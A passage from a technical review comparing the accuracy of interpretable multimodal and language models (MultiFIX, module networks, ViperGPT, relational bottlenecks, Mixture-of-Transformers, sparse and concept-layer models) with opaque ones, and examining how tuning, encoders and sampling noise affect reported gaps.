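where m is the number of negative clips per positive clip and should be at least 4. The modified version therefore counts a false alarm at a quarter of its usual weight or less. Moattari calls it equivalent to Fβ, a standard family of measures that weight the two kinds of error differently. The formulas don't match, because the weights on FP and FN always add up to one in Fβ and add up to less than one in F1-mod.

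Consider 100 clips, of which 20 are happy, so that m = 4:

| Model | Happy clips found | False alarms | Accuracy | F1 | F1-mod |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 12 of 20 | 4 of 80 | 88% | 66.7 | 72.7 |
| Eager | 18 of 20 | 20 of 80 | 78% | 62.1 | 83.7 |

The eager model makes 22 mistakes and the cautious one makes 12, but the eager model scores 11 points higher on F1-mod. Favoring the eager model could be right for screening, where missing a case may be much worse than a false alarm. The higher score doesn't show that the eager model is better at telling happy clips from the rest, because lowering the cautious model's cut-off might produce the same result.

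The forest's F1-mod was 21.8 points higher than MulT's for "happy", far more than chance would explain, and 2.9 points higher for "sad". Moattari does not say which comparison produces the 4.3% figure. The closest match is "sad", where the forest's 69.5 is about 4.4% higher than MulT's 66.6 in relative terms.

Some of the large lead for "happy" may come from training the forest on fewer negative clips, which tends to make it predict "happy" more often. This can't explain the whole lead, because XGBoost reached 61.8 without any clips removed. A fairer comparison would use MulT's F1-mod with an adjusted cut-off, which Moattari did not report.

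### MultiFIX: replacing networks with formulas

In *A Step towards Interpretable Multimodal AI Models with MultiFIX*, Malafaia, Schlender and colleagues (2025) train a neural network and then replace parts of it. One sub-network reduces an image to at most three numbers, another does the same for a table of measurements, and a third predicts the label from these numbers.

After training, an evolutionary algorithm searches for short formulas to replace the second and third sub-networks. It builds them from arithmetic, comparisons, "and", "or" and if-then-else, and keeps improving the ones that work best. The final model is only partly interpretable by design because it keeps the image network, which still needs a post-hoc method, Grad-CAM, to highlight the parts of the image that affected each feature.

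The tests use 1,000 artificial images, each containing some combination of a circle, a rectangle and a triangle. Each image is paired with ten random numbers, x₁ to x₁₀. The scores are balanced accuracies, which average the accuracy for each class.

| Problem | Rule for the label | Neural network | Change with formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | Circle, and x₁ > x₂ | 93.9 | 0.6 (direction not stated) |
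| XOR | Exactly one of: circle, x₁ > x₂ | 91.8 | +3.5 |
| Multifeature | Circle and x₁ > x₂, or no triangle and x₃ > x₄ | 79.9 | +2.0 |
| Multiclass | Four classes, one per combination of circle and x₁ > x₂ | 91.9 | +7.5 |

The formulas improved the score on three problems and made almost no difference on the fourth. In the XOR problem, networks given only the image or only the numbers did little better than guessing, at 50.2% and 55.2%. The formula recovered the correct logic in an unexpected form. Its numerical feature was high when x₁ was *smaller* than x₂, and the final formula reversed the answer to compensate.

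These problems are unusually favourable to formulas because a short formula generated every label. The network has to approximate x₁ > x₂ from examples, while the algorithm can find a nearly exact expression for it. In such cases, restricting the model to formulas removes estimation error and adds little approximation error. There may be no short formula for predicting death from a scan and blood tests.

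The table also shows only the effect of replacing the original network's parts with formulas. That network already had to reduce each modality to three numbers or fewer, and the comparison leaves out any accuracy lost to this restriction. An unrestricted network might have scored higher on a task that needs more features.

The Multifeature problem shows some of this difficulty. It needs separate features for the circle and the triangle, but the image network mixed the two, and the model could not reliably detect a triangle when a circle was also present. The resulting formula was longer, and Malafaia and colleagues concede that it is not easy to interpret. They planned to test MultiFIX on real-world data next.

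## Does the gap widen in visual question answering and in large pretrained models?

Answering questions about photographs often takes several steps and requires both the image and the text, which is why LXMERT lost 19 to 30 points on such questions when Hessel and Lee removed its interactions between the two. Modular systems make the steps readable by writing them as a short program. If the program can call an opaque vision-language model, it scores within about 2.5 points of that model on most tests. A design that must answer using only written statements about the image has a much wider gap, at 6 to 27 points on GQA. No published test seems to compare a large multimodal model trained for interpretability with a matched opaque model, so the remaining evidence on large models is indirect.

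### How a program answers a question

*Analyzing Modular Approaches for Visual Question Decomposition* (Khandelwal, Pavlick and Sun, 2023) gives the example "How many black cats are in the image?", which a program can answer in three steps.

1. Find: an object detector draws a box around every cat.
2. Filter: a network that compares images with text checks each box for a black cat and drops the others.
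3. Count: ordinary code returns the number of boxes left.

If the photograph shows two black cats and the program answers "1", anyone can look at the boxes after the first step to see whether the detector missed a cat, and at those after the second to see whether the filter rejected a black one, although the detector and the filter are still opaque networks. Unlike routing, the program doesn't measure how much the text or the image contributed, but the question determines the program, and the image determines what each step returns.

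A chain of steps can lose accuracy because mistakes accumulate. If each of three steps is right 95% of the time, independently of the others, all three are right only 86% of the time. An end-to-end network doesn't have to reduce the image to a list of bounding boxes, so faint evidence of a half-hidden cat can still affect its answer.

### Module networks, 2015 to 2019

Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues introduced the first systems of this kind in *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks* (2015). A grammatical parser turns each question into a layout of modules, which are small neural networks trained together. *Survey of Recent Advances in Visual Question Answering* (2017) describes the main modules. "Find" gives every region of the image a weight, "describe" predicts an answer from the image and those weights, and "measure" uses the weights alone to predict whether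 something is present or how many there are.

Andreas and colleagues reported the best results at the time on a dataset of photographs and on a new one of abstract shapes. Another survey, *Visual Question Answering* (2016), found that module networks generally outperformed competing models on questions with a compositional structure, but that the parser's simplifications discarded some grammatical cues. The final answer also depended on a recurrent network that processed the question. This makes the design less transparent than it looks, because that network could predict "yellow" for any question about a banana's colour, whatever the modules' output.

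The next benchmark, CLEVR, has around 700,000 examples with computer-generated images of cubes, spheres and cylinders. The parser often failed on its long questions. According to *CLEVR* (2016), module networks fell back on a default layout for 28.9% of a sample of its questions, against 7.8% of a sample from the older VQA dataset. *Learning to Reason* (2017) replaced the parser with a network that learns to predict the layout. On CLEVR, this version made almost 50% fewer errors than the best attention-based models, which are harder to interpret.

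That advantage depended on the questions. A later module network in *Structure Learning for Neural Module Networks* (2019) reached 89.9% on CLEVR. On CLEVR-Humans, which has the same images but questions written by people, it reached only 66.4% after fine-tuning on those questions. It scored about 55% and 58% in two tests on natural images. An opaque network would also score lower on human questions, so the small set of modules can't explain the whole 23.5-point drop. But a program generated CLEVR's questions from a fixed list of operations, so they are well suited to a model built from such operations.

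Two other designs replaced the image with a readable representation. The neural-symbolic system of Yi and colleagues (2018) converts a CLEVR image into a table of objects and runs its program on the table. It answered almost every question correctly, but some opaque networks of the same period also came close to a perfect score, so CLEVR could no longer reveal a gap. Hudson and Manning's Neural State Machine (2019) builds a graph of the objects in a GQA photograph and their relations, then reasons over the graph. Its accuracy was similar to that of LXMERT, an end-to-end transformer from the same year. Both were trained on GQA, so their scores are not comparable with the zero-shot scores below.

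### Programs written by language models

VisProg and ViperGPT (both 2023) have a language model write the program, so they need no training on the task. *Transductive Visual Programming* (2025) explains that VisProg uses a small special-purpose language, ViperGPT uses Python, and a fixed set of tools limits both.

ViperGPT's published zero-shot scores were 48.1% on GQA and 51.9% on OK-VQA, a dataset of questions that require outside knowledge. The published scores for BLIP-2, an end-to-end vision-language model, were 44.7% and 45.9%. ViperGPT, the readable system, scored 3.4 and 6.0 points higher, but it uses BLIP-2 as one of its tools, and its designers chose a different set of tools for each benchmark.

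Khandelwal and colleagues reran BLIP-2 and ViperGPT, giving ViperGPT the same full set of tools every time. A language model judged the open answers in the table, because exact matching rejects good answers such as "riding a horse" for "horseback riding". The last two rows show ordinary multiple-choice accuracy. G is the gap between BLIP-2 and the full ViperGPT.

| Benchmark (zero-shot) | BLIP-2 | ViperGPT | G | ViperGPT without BLIP-2 | ViperGPT with only BLIP-2 |
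|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA v2 | 64.8 | 63.9 | 0.9 | 55.0 | 61.0 |
| GQA | 51.1 | 52.6 | −1.5 | 46.9 | 45.5 |
| OK-VQA | 59.5 | 57.1 | 2.4 | 49.6 | 53.0 |
| A-OKVQA | 63.5 | 61.7 | 1.8 | 44.9 | 57.8 |
| A-OKVQA, multiple choice | 26.2 | 52.9 | −26.7 | 43.1 | 58.9 |
| ScienceQA, multiple choice | 37.0 | 36.0 | 1.0 | 33.2 | 47.7 |

On the four tests with open-ended answers, ViperGPT trailed BLIP-2 by 0.9 points on average. When answers were scored by exact matching, it led by 2.1 points on GQA and trailed by 3.6 on OK-VQA. Khandelwal and colleagues conclude that most of ViperGPT's published advantage came from choosing tools for each task.

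ViperGPT's large lead over BLIP-2 on multiple-choice A-OKVQA probably has little to do with programs. BLIP-2's 26.2% is close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. BLIP-2 picked the option to which it assigned the highest probability, whereas another language model matched ViperGPT's free-text answer to the nearest option. ViperGPT scored even higher with BLIP-2 as its only tool, so the other tools can't explain the lead.

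The small gaps in the table are weak evidence that readable programs lose little or no accuracy, because a program can pass the entire question to BLIP-2 in one line. That line is readable but doesn't explain the answer, much like a router that gives all its weight to the route with every modality. When Khandelwal and colleagues removed BLIP-2 from ViperGPT, the system trailed BLIP-2 by 4.2 points on GQA, about 10 on VQA v2 and OK-VQA, and 18.6 on A-OKVQA. Those figures are a better estimate of the accuracy lost by breaking a question into steps that people can check, at least with the tools of 2023.

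Some programs also fail to run, with runtime errors on 1% to 3% of questions with open answers and 12% to 18% of multiple-choice ones. As an alternative, Khandelwal and colleagues used a language model to generate follow-up questions for BLIP-2, one at a time, in plain English. On open answers, this method reached 92% of the performance of ViperGPT restricted to BLIP-2, and it did better than that version on both multiple-choice tests. English steps are easier to read than Python, but the language model's final answer doesn't have to follow from them.

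### Newer program-writing systems

Program-writing systems have improved a lot since 2023, partly because of better language models. In *No Labels, No Problem*, Marsili and Gkioxari (2025) gave the same three tools to eight off-the-shelf language models and one they had trained themselves. The tools were an object detector, a depth estimator and GPT-5-mini, which answered questions about a cropped object. Accuracy on GQA questions ranged from 39.9% to 65.2%, depending only on which model wrote the programs and how it was trained. An accuracy gap measured with one program-writer may therefore be a poor guide to the gap with another.

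Perception mainly limited the accuracy of their own system, VALOR, on GQA, while its programs, the readable part, mainly limited it on spatial reasoning. VALOR started from Qwen3-8B, a small open language model, which scored 57.4% on GQA. Training the model to write better programs raised this to only 57.6%, but fine-tuning the object detector as well raised it to 64.4%. On Omni3D-Bench, a set of questions about sizes and distances in three dimensions, better programs increased accuracy from 37.5% to 43.9%, and the better detector added only 0.1 points.

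Marsili and Gkioxari also report that VALOR outperforms models that answer directly. The comparison isn't matched, because VALOR combines several networks, including GPT-5-mini, which is itself a capable vision-language model. *pySpatial* (2026) similarly uses GPT-4o to write Python programs for spatial questions, and researchers can inspect, debug and edit these programs.

Systems trained on GQA need a separate comparison. *Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs* (2025) uses only the correct final answers to train the networks that a program calls, and improves VisProg on GQA by 3.7%. In the same study, fine-tuning InternVL1.5, an end-to-end model, raised its accuracy from 63.2% to 64.6%. VisProg gained more from training, perhaps because its tools had more to learn about the dataset, but these gains don't show how far it still trails InternVL1.5.

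### Answering from written statements alone

The closest thing to a matched comparison on current benchmarks is in *Relational Bottleneck Models* (Yamaguchi and Nishida, 2026), which tests one vision-language model in two ways. The model either answers directly from the image, or first describes the image and then answers without access to it. Both versions use the same weights and get no training on the task. Yamaguchi and Nishida write that theirs is the first zero-shot vision-language model with built-in interpretability.

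In the first stage, the model sees the image and the question and writes up to five statements, each consisting of a subject, a relation and an object, such as "pancake, is on, plate". It also gives each statement an importance score between 0 and 1. In the second stage, it no longer has the image. It predicts the next word of the answer separately from each statement, and the method combines the predictions as

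p(y) ∝ Πₖ p(y | rₖ, q)^wₖ

where y is a possible next word, q is the question, rₖ is the k-th statement and wₖ is its weight, which comes from a softmax over the importance scores. The formula leaves out the words of the answer that the model has already written, which it also takes into account.

The table shows the score for direct answers, the score for answers through the statements, and the gap G. TextVQA contains questions about text in photographs, MME tests a broad range of abilities, and MMMU and MMMU-Pro contain university-level exam questions. The COCO figures measure how closely a caption matches human captions and aren't percentages.

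| Benchmark (direct, statements, G) | Qwen3-VL-8B | Gemma3-12B | InternVL3.5-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GQA | 60.73, 54.98, 5.75 | 44.17, 17.42, 26.75 | 61.41, 48.03, 13.38 |
| TextVQA | 78.34, 68.76, 9.58 | 76.08, 60.40, 15.68 | 78.34, 69.44, 8.90 |
| MME | 89.30, 69.00, 20.30 | 84.16, 64.03, 20.13 | 87.19, 71.32, 15.87 |
| COCO captions | 21.02, 20.83, 0.19 | 33.14, 18.94, 14.20 | 52.93, 18.96, 33.97 |
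| MMMU | 42.00, 37.78, 4.22 | 38.33, 44.56, −6.23 | 47.56, 38.56, 9.00 |
| MMMU-Pro | 23.29, 15.14, 8.15 | 17.86, 20.35, −2.49 | 22.83, 15.90, 6.93 |

The readable version lost accuracy in 16 of the 18 comparisons, often by more than 10 points. Both exceptions involve Gemma on exam questions, probably because writing something down before answering helps. When Gemma wrote out its reasoning with the image still available, it scored 45.11 on MMMU and 20.58 on MMMU-Pro, slightly higher than with the statements alone.

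These gaps are similar in size to those of small concept bottlenecks on hard tasks. As with those models, accuracy depends on the vocabulary. Yamaguchi and Nishida also tested a version that writes up to ten separate concepts instead of relations. On GQA, it trailed direct answers by 14.0 points with Qwen, 31.6 with Gemma and 15.7 with InternVL.

Much of the remaining gap may come from how the method combines the statements. Taking the logarithm of the formula turns the product into a sum in which each term depends on only one statement, so the method struggles when an answer requires two statements together. Suppose the question is "What food is near the fork?" and the statements are "pancake, is on, round plate", "salad, is on, square plate" and "fork, is next to, square plate". A person who reads all three will answer "salad", but no single statement favours salad over pancake.

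An ablation supports this explanation. When Qwen read all the statements at once, still without the image, its accuracy on 100 GQA questions rose from 53% to 59%, close to the 60.7% it scored on the full test when answering directly. With only 100 questions, the 6-point gain could partly be chance. But when Qwen reads the statements together, nobody can tell how much each one contributed.

Better statements also helped Qwen, whose GQA accuracy rose from 55.0% to 59.3% when Yamaguchi and Nishida supplied statements from the stronger Gemini 3 Flash. Accuracy fell to 12.4% with randomly chosen statements, which confirms that the answers depend on them. But Gemini's statements may simply have contained Gemini's answer, and they raised InternVL's score by less than a point.

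It is harder to explain why the importance scores matter so much. Weighting the statements equally lowered accuracy on the 100 questions from 53% to 38%. But a softmax over scores between 0 and 1 can never give one statement more than about 2.7 times the weight of another, so the original weights must already have been fairly equal.

The gap did not reliably narrow as models got larger. On GQA, the gap was 12.8 points for the smallest Qwen model (4 billion parameters), 5.8 for the middle one and 8.3 for the largest (32 billion). For InternVL it fell from 13.9 with the smallest model to 9.0 with the largest, but for Gemma it rose from 6.2 to 12.6. All these models are far smaller than the leading commercial systems.

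Speed also differs. On MMMU-Pro, an answer through statements took 7.89 seconds and a direct one 1.17 seconds.

### Separate parameters for each modality

Mixture-of-Transformers (MoT) looks like a natural candidate for a large transparent model because it gives each modality its own parameters. Liang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture-of-Transformers*, trained versions with up to 7 billion parameters from scratch. In an ordinary "dense" transformer, the same weights process every token, whether it represents a word, a piece of an image or a fragment of speech. In MoT, the modality of each token determines the weights. If token i has modality mᵢ, its query, key and value are

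qᵢ = xᵢW_Q(mᵢ),  kᵢ = xᵢW_K(mᵢ),  vᵢ = xᵢW_V(mᵢ)

where xᵢ is the token's vector and W_Q(mᵢ), W_K(mᵢ) and W_V(mᵢ) are the matrices for that modality. Attention then runs over all the tokens together, with the same softmax formula as in MulT. Afterwards, each token again goes through layers that belong to its modality.

Liang and colleagues wanted to save computation. They had found that dense models keep text, image and speech tokens in separate regions of their internal space, and that the modalities often conflict during training. Separate weights let each modality develop independently, and because a fixed rule selects the weights, there is no router to train.

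MoT uses the same computation per token as the dense model, so the comparisons are fair in that respect. In the first test, both models learned to predict text and image tokens. The 7-billion-parameter MoT matched the dense model's final validation losses after 55.8% of the training. With speech added, it matched the dense model on speech with 37.2% of the computation.

In the second test, the models learned to generate images by diffusion, which starts from noise and gradually removes it. MoT needed 30% of the steps to match the dense model's training loss on images, but it showed little or no improvement on text. Its image captions were better at every model size in the table. The table uses the same caption measure as above, on a scale a hundred times smaller.

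| Size (parameters used per token) | Dense | MoT |
|---|---|---|
| 163 million | 0.147 | 0.232 |
| 760 million | 0.251 | 0.320 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.286 | 0.335 |

MoT stores a separate set of weights for each modality, so it has more parameters in total than the dense model, even though each token uses the same number in both models. Liang and colleagues partly control for this with a four-expert mixture-of-experts model that has even more parameters. That model generally did worse than MoT on images and speech, so extra parameters alone don't explain the result.

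MoT's separate weights for each modality did not reduce quality at equal compute, and they improved it for images and speech. But this result tells us very little about how much accuracy a transparent model loses, because MoT is hardly more transparent than a dense model. Its shared attention mixes the modalities in every layer, as MulT's does, so a reader can tell which weights handled each token but not how much the text or the voice contributed to the output.

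Making the design transparent would require restricting the shared attention, for example by keeping the modalities separate until a final step adds up their contributions. That might well remove the advantage, because MoT relates a caption to its image through the shared attention.

### Language models with few connections

The largest models that researchers have trained specifically for interpretability process only text. They can show whether the accuracy gap between interpretable and standard models widens with size, but because they don't combine modalities, they are only indirect evidence about multimodal models.

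In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code. They forced most of the weights to be zero, leaving as few as about one in a thousand non-zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. For each of 20 simple tasks, they then removed as much of the network as they could while keeping its performance at a fixed level. This left a "circuit" that a person can study.

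One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects quotation marks, a second distinguishes single from double, and an attention head copies that information to the end of the string. Researchers studied three circuits by hand, and each took roughly a day of one researcher's work to understand.

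When sparse and dense models had the same overall loss on the training data, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller. This comparison holds capability fixed, so it doesn't give an accuracy gap. For a fixed total size, however, setting more weights to zero made the models less capable. Larger models improved the trade-off between capability and interpretability, but Gao and colleagues could not scale sparse models beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights without losing interpretability. They consider sparse models extremely inefficient to train and unlikely ever to match the best dense ones.

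A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that people can explain a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights individually, which is not true of dense models. This is further evidence that sparsity makes models easier to interpret, but it doesn't change the loss in accuracy.

### Language models with a concept layer

Concept layers have reached a much larger scale. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that strict concept bottlenecks often lose accuracy by discarding information. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, avoid this problem with Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. Just before the model predicts a word, it splits its internal vector h into three parts:

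h = k + u + ε

Here k is a weighted sum of vectors for more than 33,000 named concepts, u is a similar sum for about three times as many concepts that the model learned without names, and ε is the remainder. The model's last step is linear, so the score of each possible next word is exactly the sum of the contributions from these three parts.

Since ε contains whatever the concepts miss, the three parts always add up to the original vector. The concept layer therefore doesn't limit what the model can compute. As with MRO, any loss of accuracy must come from training, which here randomly drops ε so that the model learns to rely on the concepts. Madsen and colleagues tried removing ε altogether in smaller models, but kept it because those models lost too much capability.

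Concepts reportedly account for 87.6% of Steerling's scores, measured by the size of their contributions, but that figure includes unnamed concepts. If a word's score consisted of 2 from named concepts, 7 from unnamed ones and 1 from the remainder, concepts would account for 90% of the score, but a reader could make sense of only the fifth that came from named concepts.

Madsen and colleagues also ran a well-matched experiment on how the concept layer affects performance. They trained two types of language model with and without the layer, on the same data and across a thousandfold range of compute. One type predicts words from left to right, and the other, like Steerling, fills in masked words. Each tenfold increase in compute lowered the best loss of the left-to-right models by about 13% without the concept layer and 15% with it. For the masked-word models, the figures were 11% and 15%.

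They conclude that interpretability imposes a small, fixed cost that doesn't grow with scale. The concept models' faster improvement suggests that the cost isn't growing, but it isn't evidence that they will eventually win. The concept layer makes up about 89% of the parameters in a 10-million-parameter model and only 4% in Steerling, so it burdens small models much more than large ones. Steerling's loss was 2.72, somewhat worse than the 2.61 they predicted from the smaller models.

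Steerling compares less favourably with other models of similar size. It averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, against 57.8% for six opaque models. Those models were trained on different data and with 2 to 16 times as much compute. If the extra compute improved their scores, the 6.2-point gap overstates the accuracy lost to the concept layer.

Steerling did beat two of the six on average score, leading LLaMA2 7B by 3.4 points and DeepSeek 7B by 2.3. But this was entirely due to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, on which Steerling scored 44.4%, LLaMA2 13.1% and DeepSeek 17.4%. Without GSM8K, Steerling's average was 52.9%, below LLaMA2's 54.0% and DeepSeek's 54.6%. Steerling's last phase of pretraining included extra mathematics.

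The gap to newer models was larger after all the models had been trained to follow instructions. On six benchmarks, Steerling averaged 33.6%, compared with 54.7% for LLaDA 8B, an opaque model that also generates text by filling in masked words.

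## How much of the reported gap comes from tuning, encoders and chance?

Most of the accuracy gaps between transparent fusion models and MulT are smaller than 4 points. Two equally good models can differ by that much if one gets more tuning or a better encoder, or if the test set is small. The broadest evidence on these effects comes from a benchmark that was not designed to study transparency.

### Nineteen methods under one protocol

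Rheude, Eils and Wild (2025), in *Fusion or Confusion?*, reimplemented 19 multimodal methods, including MulT, and tested them on nine datasets with 2,199 to 488,131 examples. They compared them with SimBaMM, a deliberately simple model of their own:

1. A separate encoder turns each modality into one or more vectors.
2. A linear layer brings all the vectors to the same length.
3. An ordinary transformer lets the vectors attend to one another and masks any missing modality.
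4. A final layer turns the result into a prediction.

The main statistical comparison uses SimBaMM-CLS, which represents each modality as a single vector, so its transformer can't link a word to a particular moment of sound the way MulT can.

All the methods used the same encoders on each dataset and the same rules for setting initial weights. Rheude and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation, dividing each dataset into five parts and testing on each part in turn after training on the other four. In each round, nobody appeared in both the training and the test data.

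An automated search tried 500 configurations of SimBaMM. Every other method started from the resulting settings and got 100 further runs to tune its own components. Most baselines receive less tuning than this, but the encoder settings were chosen for SimBaMM, which may give it a small advantage.

The table shows means and standard deviations over the five folds. The first four rows are AUROC for medical predictions, and the rest are accuracies for sentiment or emotion. OGM-GE is one of the 19 methods.

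| Dataset | MulT | SimBaMM-CLS | OGM-GE | Best single modality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC HAIM | 68.7 ± 3.0 | 69.9 ± 2.5 | 70.7 ± 3.0 | 70.4 ± 2.0 (X-ray) |
| MIMIC Symile | 63.7 ± 1.4 | 63.2 ± 1.5 | 61.5 ± 3.4 | 64.5 ± 3.0 (X-ray) |
| INSPECT | 65.1 ± 0.4 | 65.6 ± 0.6 | 64.3 ± 0.2 | 65.7 ± 0.3 (records) |
| UK Biobank | Out of memory | 79.6 ± 0.8 | 79.8 ± 0.8 | 75.6 ± 1.0 (records) |
| CMU-MOSI, seven classes | 35.8 ± 3.1 | 32.3 ± 5.4 | 31.5 ± 2.6 | 40.8 ± 2.4 (text) |
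| CMU-MOSEI, seven classes | 51.5 ± 0.6 | 49.4 ± 1.5 | 42.7 ± 5.4 | 51.4 ± 0.6 (text) |
| CH-SIMS, five classes | 49.8 ± 10.2 | 50.9 ± 4.2 | 56.2 ± 3.1 | 54.6 ± 2.2 (text) |
| CH-SIMS v2, five classes | 39.9 ± 10.0 | 43.5 ± 1.4 | 36.9 ± 2.4 | 42.8 ± 1.4 (text) |
| CREMA-D, emotions | 61.0 ± 3.7 | 67.2 ± 3.1 | 62.8 ± 3.1 | 60.8 ± 3.2 (sound) |

MulT beat SimBaMM-CLS on three of the eight datasets where it ran, but it beat the best single modality on only two, by 0.2 points or less. On UK Biobank, which has 23 modalities, MulT would need 506 crossmodal transformers, one for each ordered pair. The ten-route clinical model described earlier would have the same scaling problem, because its number of directed pairs also grows this way.

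Rheude and colleagues compared 16 of the 19 methods across datasets by fitting a Bayesian model to the score differences on every fold. They left out the three methods designed for missing modalities. The model allows for the overlap in training data between folds and treats a difference of at most 1 point as a practical tie. For each pair of methods, it gives the probability that a win, a loss or a practical tie is the most likely outcome on a new dataset.

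No method was likely to beat SimBaMM-CLS. A network called Coupled Mamba had the highest probability of a win, at 30%, and a 67% probability of a practical tie. MulT had a 26% probability of a win, 41% of a practical tie and 33% of a loss. MulT was an estimated 0.2 points worse on average, but the 95% interval runs from 3.1 points worse to 2.3 points better, so the results don't rule out a modest advantage for MulT.

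The result also depends on how small a difference must be to count as a tie. Coupled Mamba's probability of winning rises to 64% if the limit is half a point and falls to 4% if it is 2 points.

### What the benchmark implies for transparent fusion

SimBaMM isn't transparent, because its transformer mixes the modalities and nobody can tell what each contributed. Rheude and colleagues call it "late fusion" because the encoders work separately before that step. Its near-tie with MulT suggests that models lose little accuracy on these tasks by reducing each modality to one vector before fusion. This is encouraging for designs such as MRO, which also fuse one summary per modality, but it doesn't show that a model can keep the contributions separate without losing accuracy.

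OGM-GE comes closer to testing that. It regulates how quickly each modality's encoder learns, which requires a linear fusion layer with separate weights for each modality. Its score is therefore a sum of single-modality terms, so it is an additive model, although Rheude and colleagues don't present it as transparent.

On average, OGM-GE was an estimated 1.5 points worse than SimBaMM-CLS, with a 95% interval from 4.2 points worse to 0.9 points better. It did better than MulT on three of eight datasets, by 1.8 to 6.4 points, and worse on five, by 0.8 to 8.7. OGM, another additive variant, was 1.7 points worse than SimBaMM-CLS. The models used the same encoders, so these comparisons help estimate how much accuracy is lost by using an additive model. But the training method also differed, so the fusion layer may not explain the whole difference.

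The tie between poorly trained models on the sentiment datasets is weak evidence about well-trained models. On CMU-MOSI, a text-only model was at least 5 points more accurate than every multimodal model, including SimBaMM. A model given text, sound and face could have matched it by using only the text, so the multimodal models must have overfitted or trained badly. On CMU-MOSEI, OGM's accuracy was 30.6% with a standard deviation of 17.6 points, which suggests that training failed outright on some folds.

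The benchmark also omits Multimodal Routing, MRO, InTense and I2MoE. Rheude and colleagues leave mixtures of experts and early fusion to future work. They did not include question answering about images, the task on which removing interactions reduced performance the most.

### MulT and routing in two studies

In a 2026 comparison of tree ensembles with transformers, Moattari also reran Multimodal Routing, which allows a check on the gap that Tsai and colleagues published in 2020. The gap, G, is MulT's score minus Multimodal Routing's.

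| IEMOCAP test | MulT, 2020 | Routing, 2020 | G | MulT, 2026 | Routing, 2026 | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy, accuracy | 90.7 | 87.3 | 3.4 | 86.5 | 85.6 | 0.9 |
| Happy, F1 | 88.6 | 84.7 | 3.9 | 84.8 | 79.0 | 5.8 |
| Sad, accuracy | 86.7 | 85.7 | 1.0 | 82.0 | 79.4 | 2.6 |
| Sad, F1 | 86.0 | 85.2 | 0.8 | 82.0 | 70.3 | 11.7 |

The accuracy gap for "happy" shrank from 3.4 points to 0.9, but the F1 gap grew. For "sad", the F1 gap rose from 0.8 points to 11.7. MulT's accuracy on the two emotions fell by 4.2 and 4.7 points between the studies, more than the original gap on either.

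The routing model in the rerun probably answered "no" to every clip. As noted earlier, its scores for "happy" are exactly what that constant answer would produce, and so are its scores for "sad". If 79.4% of clips were not sad, always answering "no" would give an accuracy of 79.4% and an F1 of 70.3, weighted across both answers. The implied shares of happy and sad clips are also plausible, since 13% of utterances are happy and 24% are sad in the four-emotion version of IEMOCAP that *GatedxLSTM* (2025) describes. Only routing's modified F1 scores, 50.0 and 70.3, don't fit. They should be zero for a model that never answers "yes", unless Moattari also averaged that measure over both answers.

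If this explanation is right, the 11.7-point gap comes from a failed training run rather than a weakness of routing. The same design had an F1 of 85.2 for sadness in 2020.

The 2020 gaps have a different problem because the routing paper copied its MulT scores for IEMOCAP and CMU-MOSEI sentiment instead of retraining MulT. All eleven scores are identical to those Tsai and colleagues published in the MulT paper a year earlier.

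On CMU-MOSI, which the 2020 paper did not use, it is unclear whether MulT or routing is more accurate. Moattari's table has two accuracy columns, and MulT leads by 8.4 points in the one headed "B.A." but trails by 8.1 in the one headed "Acc.". MulT's F1 score is 8.2 points higher than routing's, but the standard deviation of MulT's F1 over ten runs is 9.1.

The differences between Moattari's two opaque models, MulT and LMF-MulT, give another idea of the noise. *Low Rank Fusion based Transformers for Multimodal Sequences* (2020) introduced LMF-MulT, which adds a compressed joint signal to MulT's cross-attention, and reported similar performance for the two designs. In Moattari's tests, however, LMF-MulT was 2.9 points more accurate than MulT for "sad" and 10 points less accurate in the "Acc." column for CMU-MOSI.

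### One model, one dataset, scores from 66 to 83

MulT's two-class accuracy on CMU-MOSI varies by almost 17 points between papers:

| Experiment | MulT's accuracy |
|---|---|
| MulT paper, sound and face aligned to words | 83.0 |
| MulT paper, not aligned | 81.1 |
| InTense study, ten runs | 82.7 |
| Moattari, ten runs | 76.1 ± 9.8 or 66.2 ± 6.9, depending on the column |
| I2MoE study, three runs | 68.8 ± 0.8 |

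MulT's low score in the I2MoE study matters most because it is the baseline that I2MoE beat by 3.1 points. In the same study, low-rank fusion scored 76.63%, almost exactly the 76.4% its designers reported in 2018. MulT was 6.6 points ahead of low-rank fusion in the published scores but 7.8 points behind it in the I2MoE study.

A different test set is probably not the reason. The standard CMU-MOSI split, as given in *Trustworthy Multimodal Regression with Mixture of Normal-inverse Gamma Distributions* (2021), has 1,284 training, 229 validation and 686 test clips. Xin and colleagues describe a 70/15/15 split, which would leave about 330 test clips. But their score of 76.63% matches 1,577 correct answers out of 2,058, the total for three runs on 686 clips. No number of correct answers in three runs on 330 clips rounds to 76.63%. Their other CMU-MOSI scores also fit 686 clips.

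The remaining possible explanations are the encoders and the settings. In the original MulT, a simple convolution prepares each stream for cross-attention. Xin and colleagues instead passed every modality through a gated recurrent unit, a type of recurrent network. Their MulT had 134,402 parameters, about a third fewer than the original's roughly 200,000. They used the settings from each method's original paper and searched for new ones only when the paper gave none. The MulT paper lists settings, so MulT probably ran with values that nobody had tuned for the new encoders. The way neutral clips are scored could account for another point or two.

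Other researchers copy the 2019 scores instead of rerunning MulT. *Uncertainty-Guided Multimodal Consensus for Multimodal Sentiment Analysis* (2025) lists MulT at 83.00% and a new model at 86.59%. MulT's seven-class accuracy, mean absolute error and correlation also match the 2019 scores, but its F1 is listed as 82.0 instead of 82.8.

### How large is the sampling error?

A test set is only a sample of the clips on which a model might be used, and a different sample would give a different score. If a model's true accuracy is p and the test set has n independent clips, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

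SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

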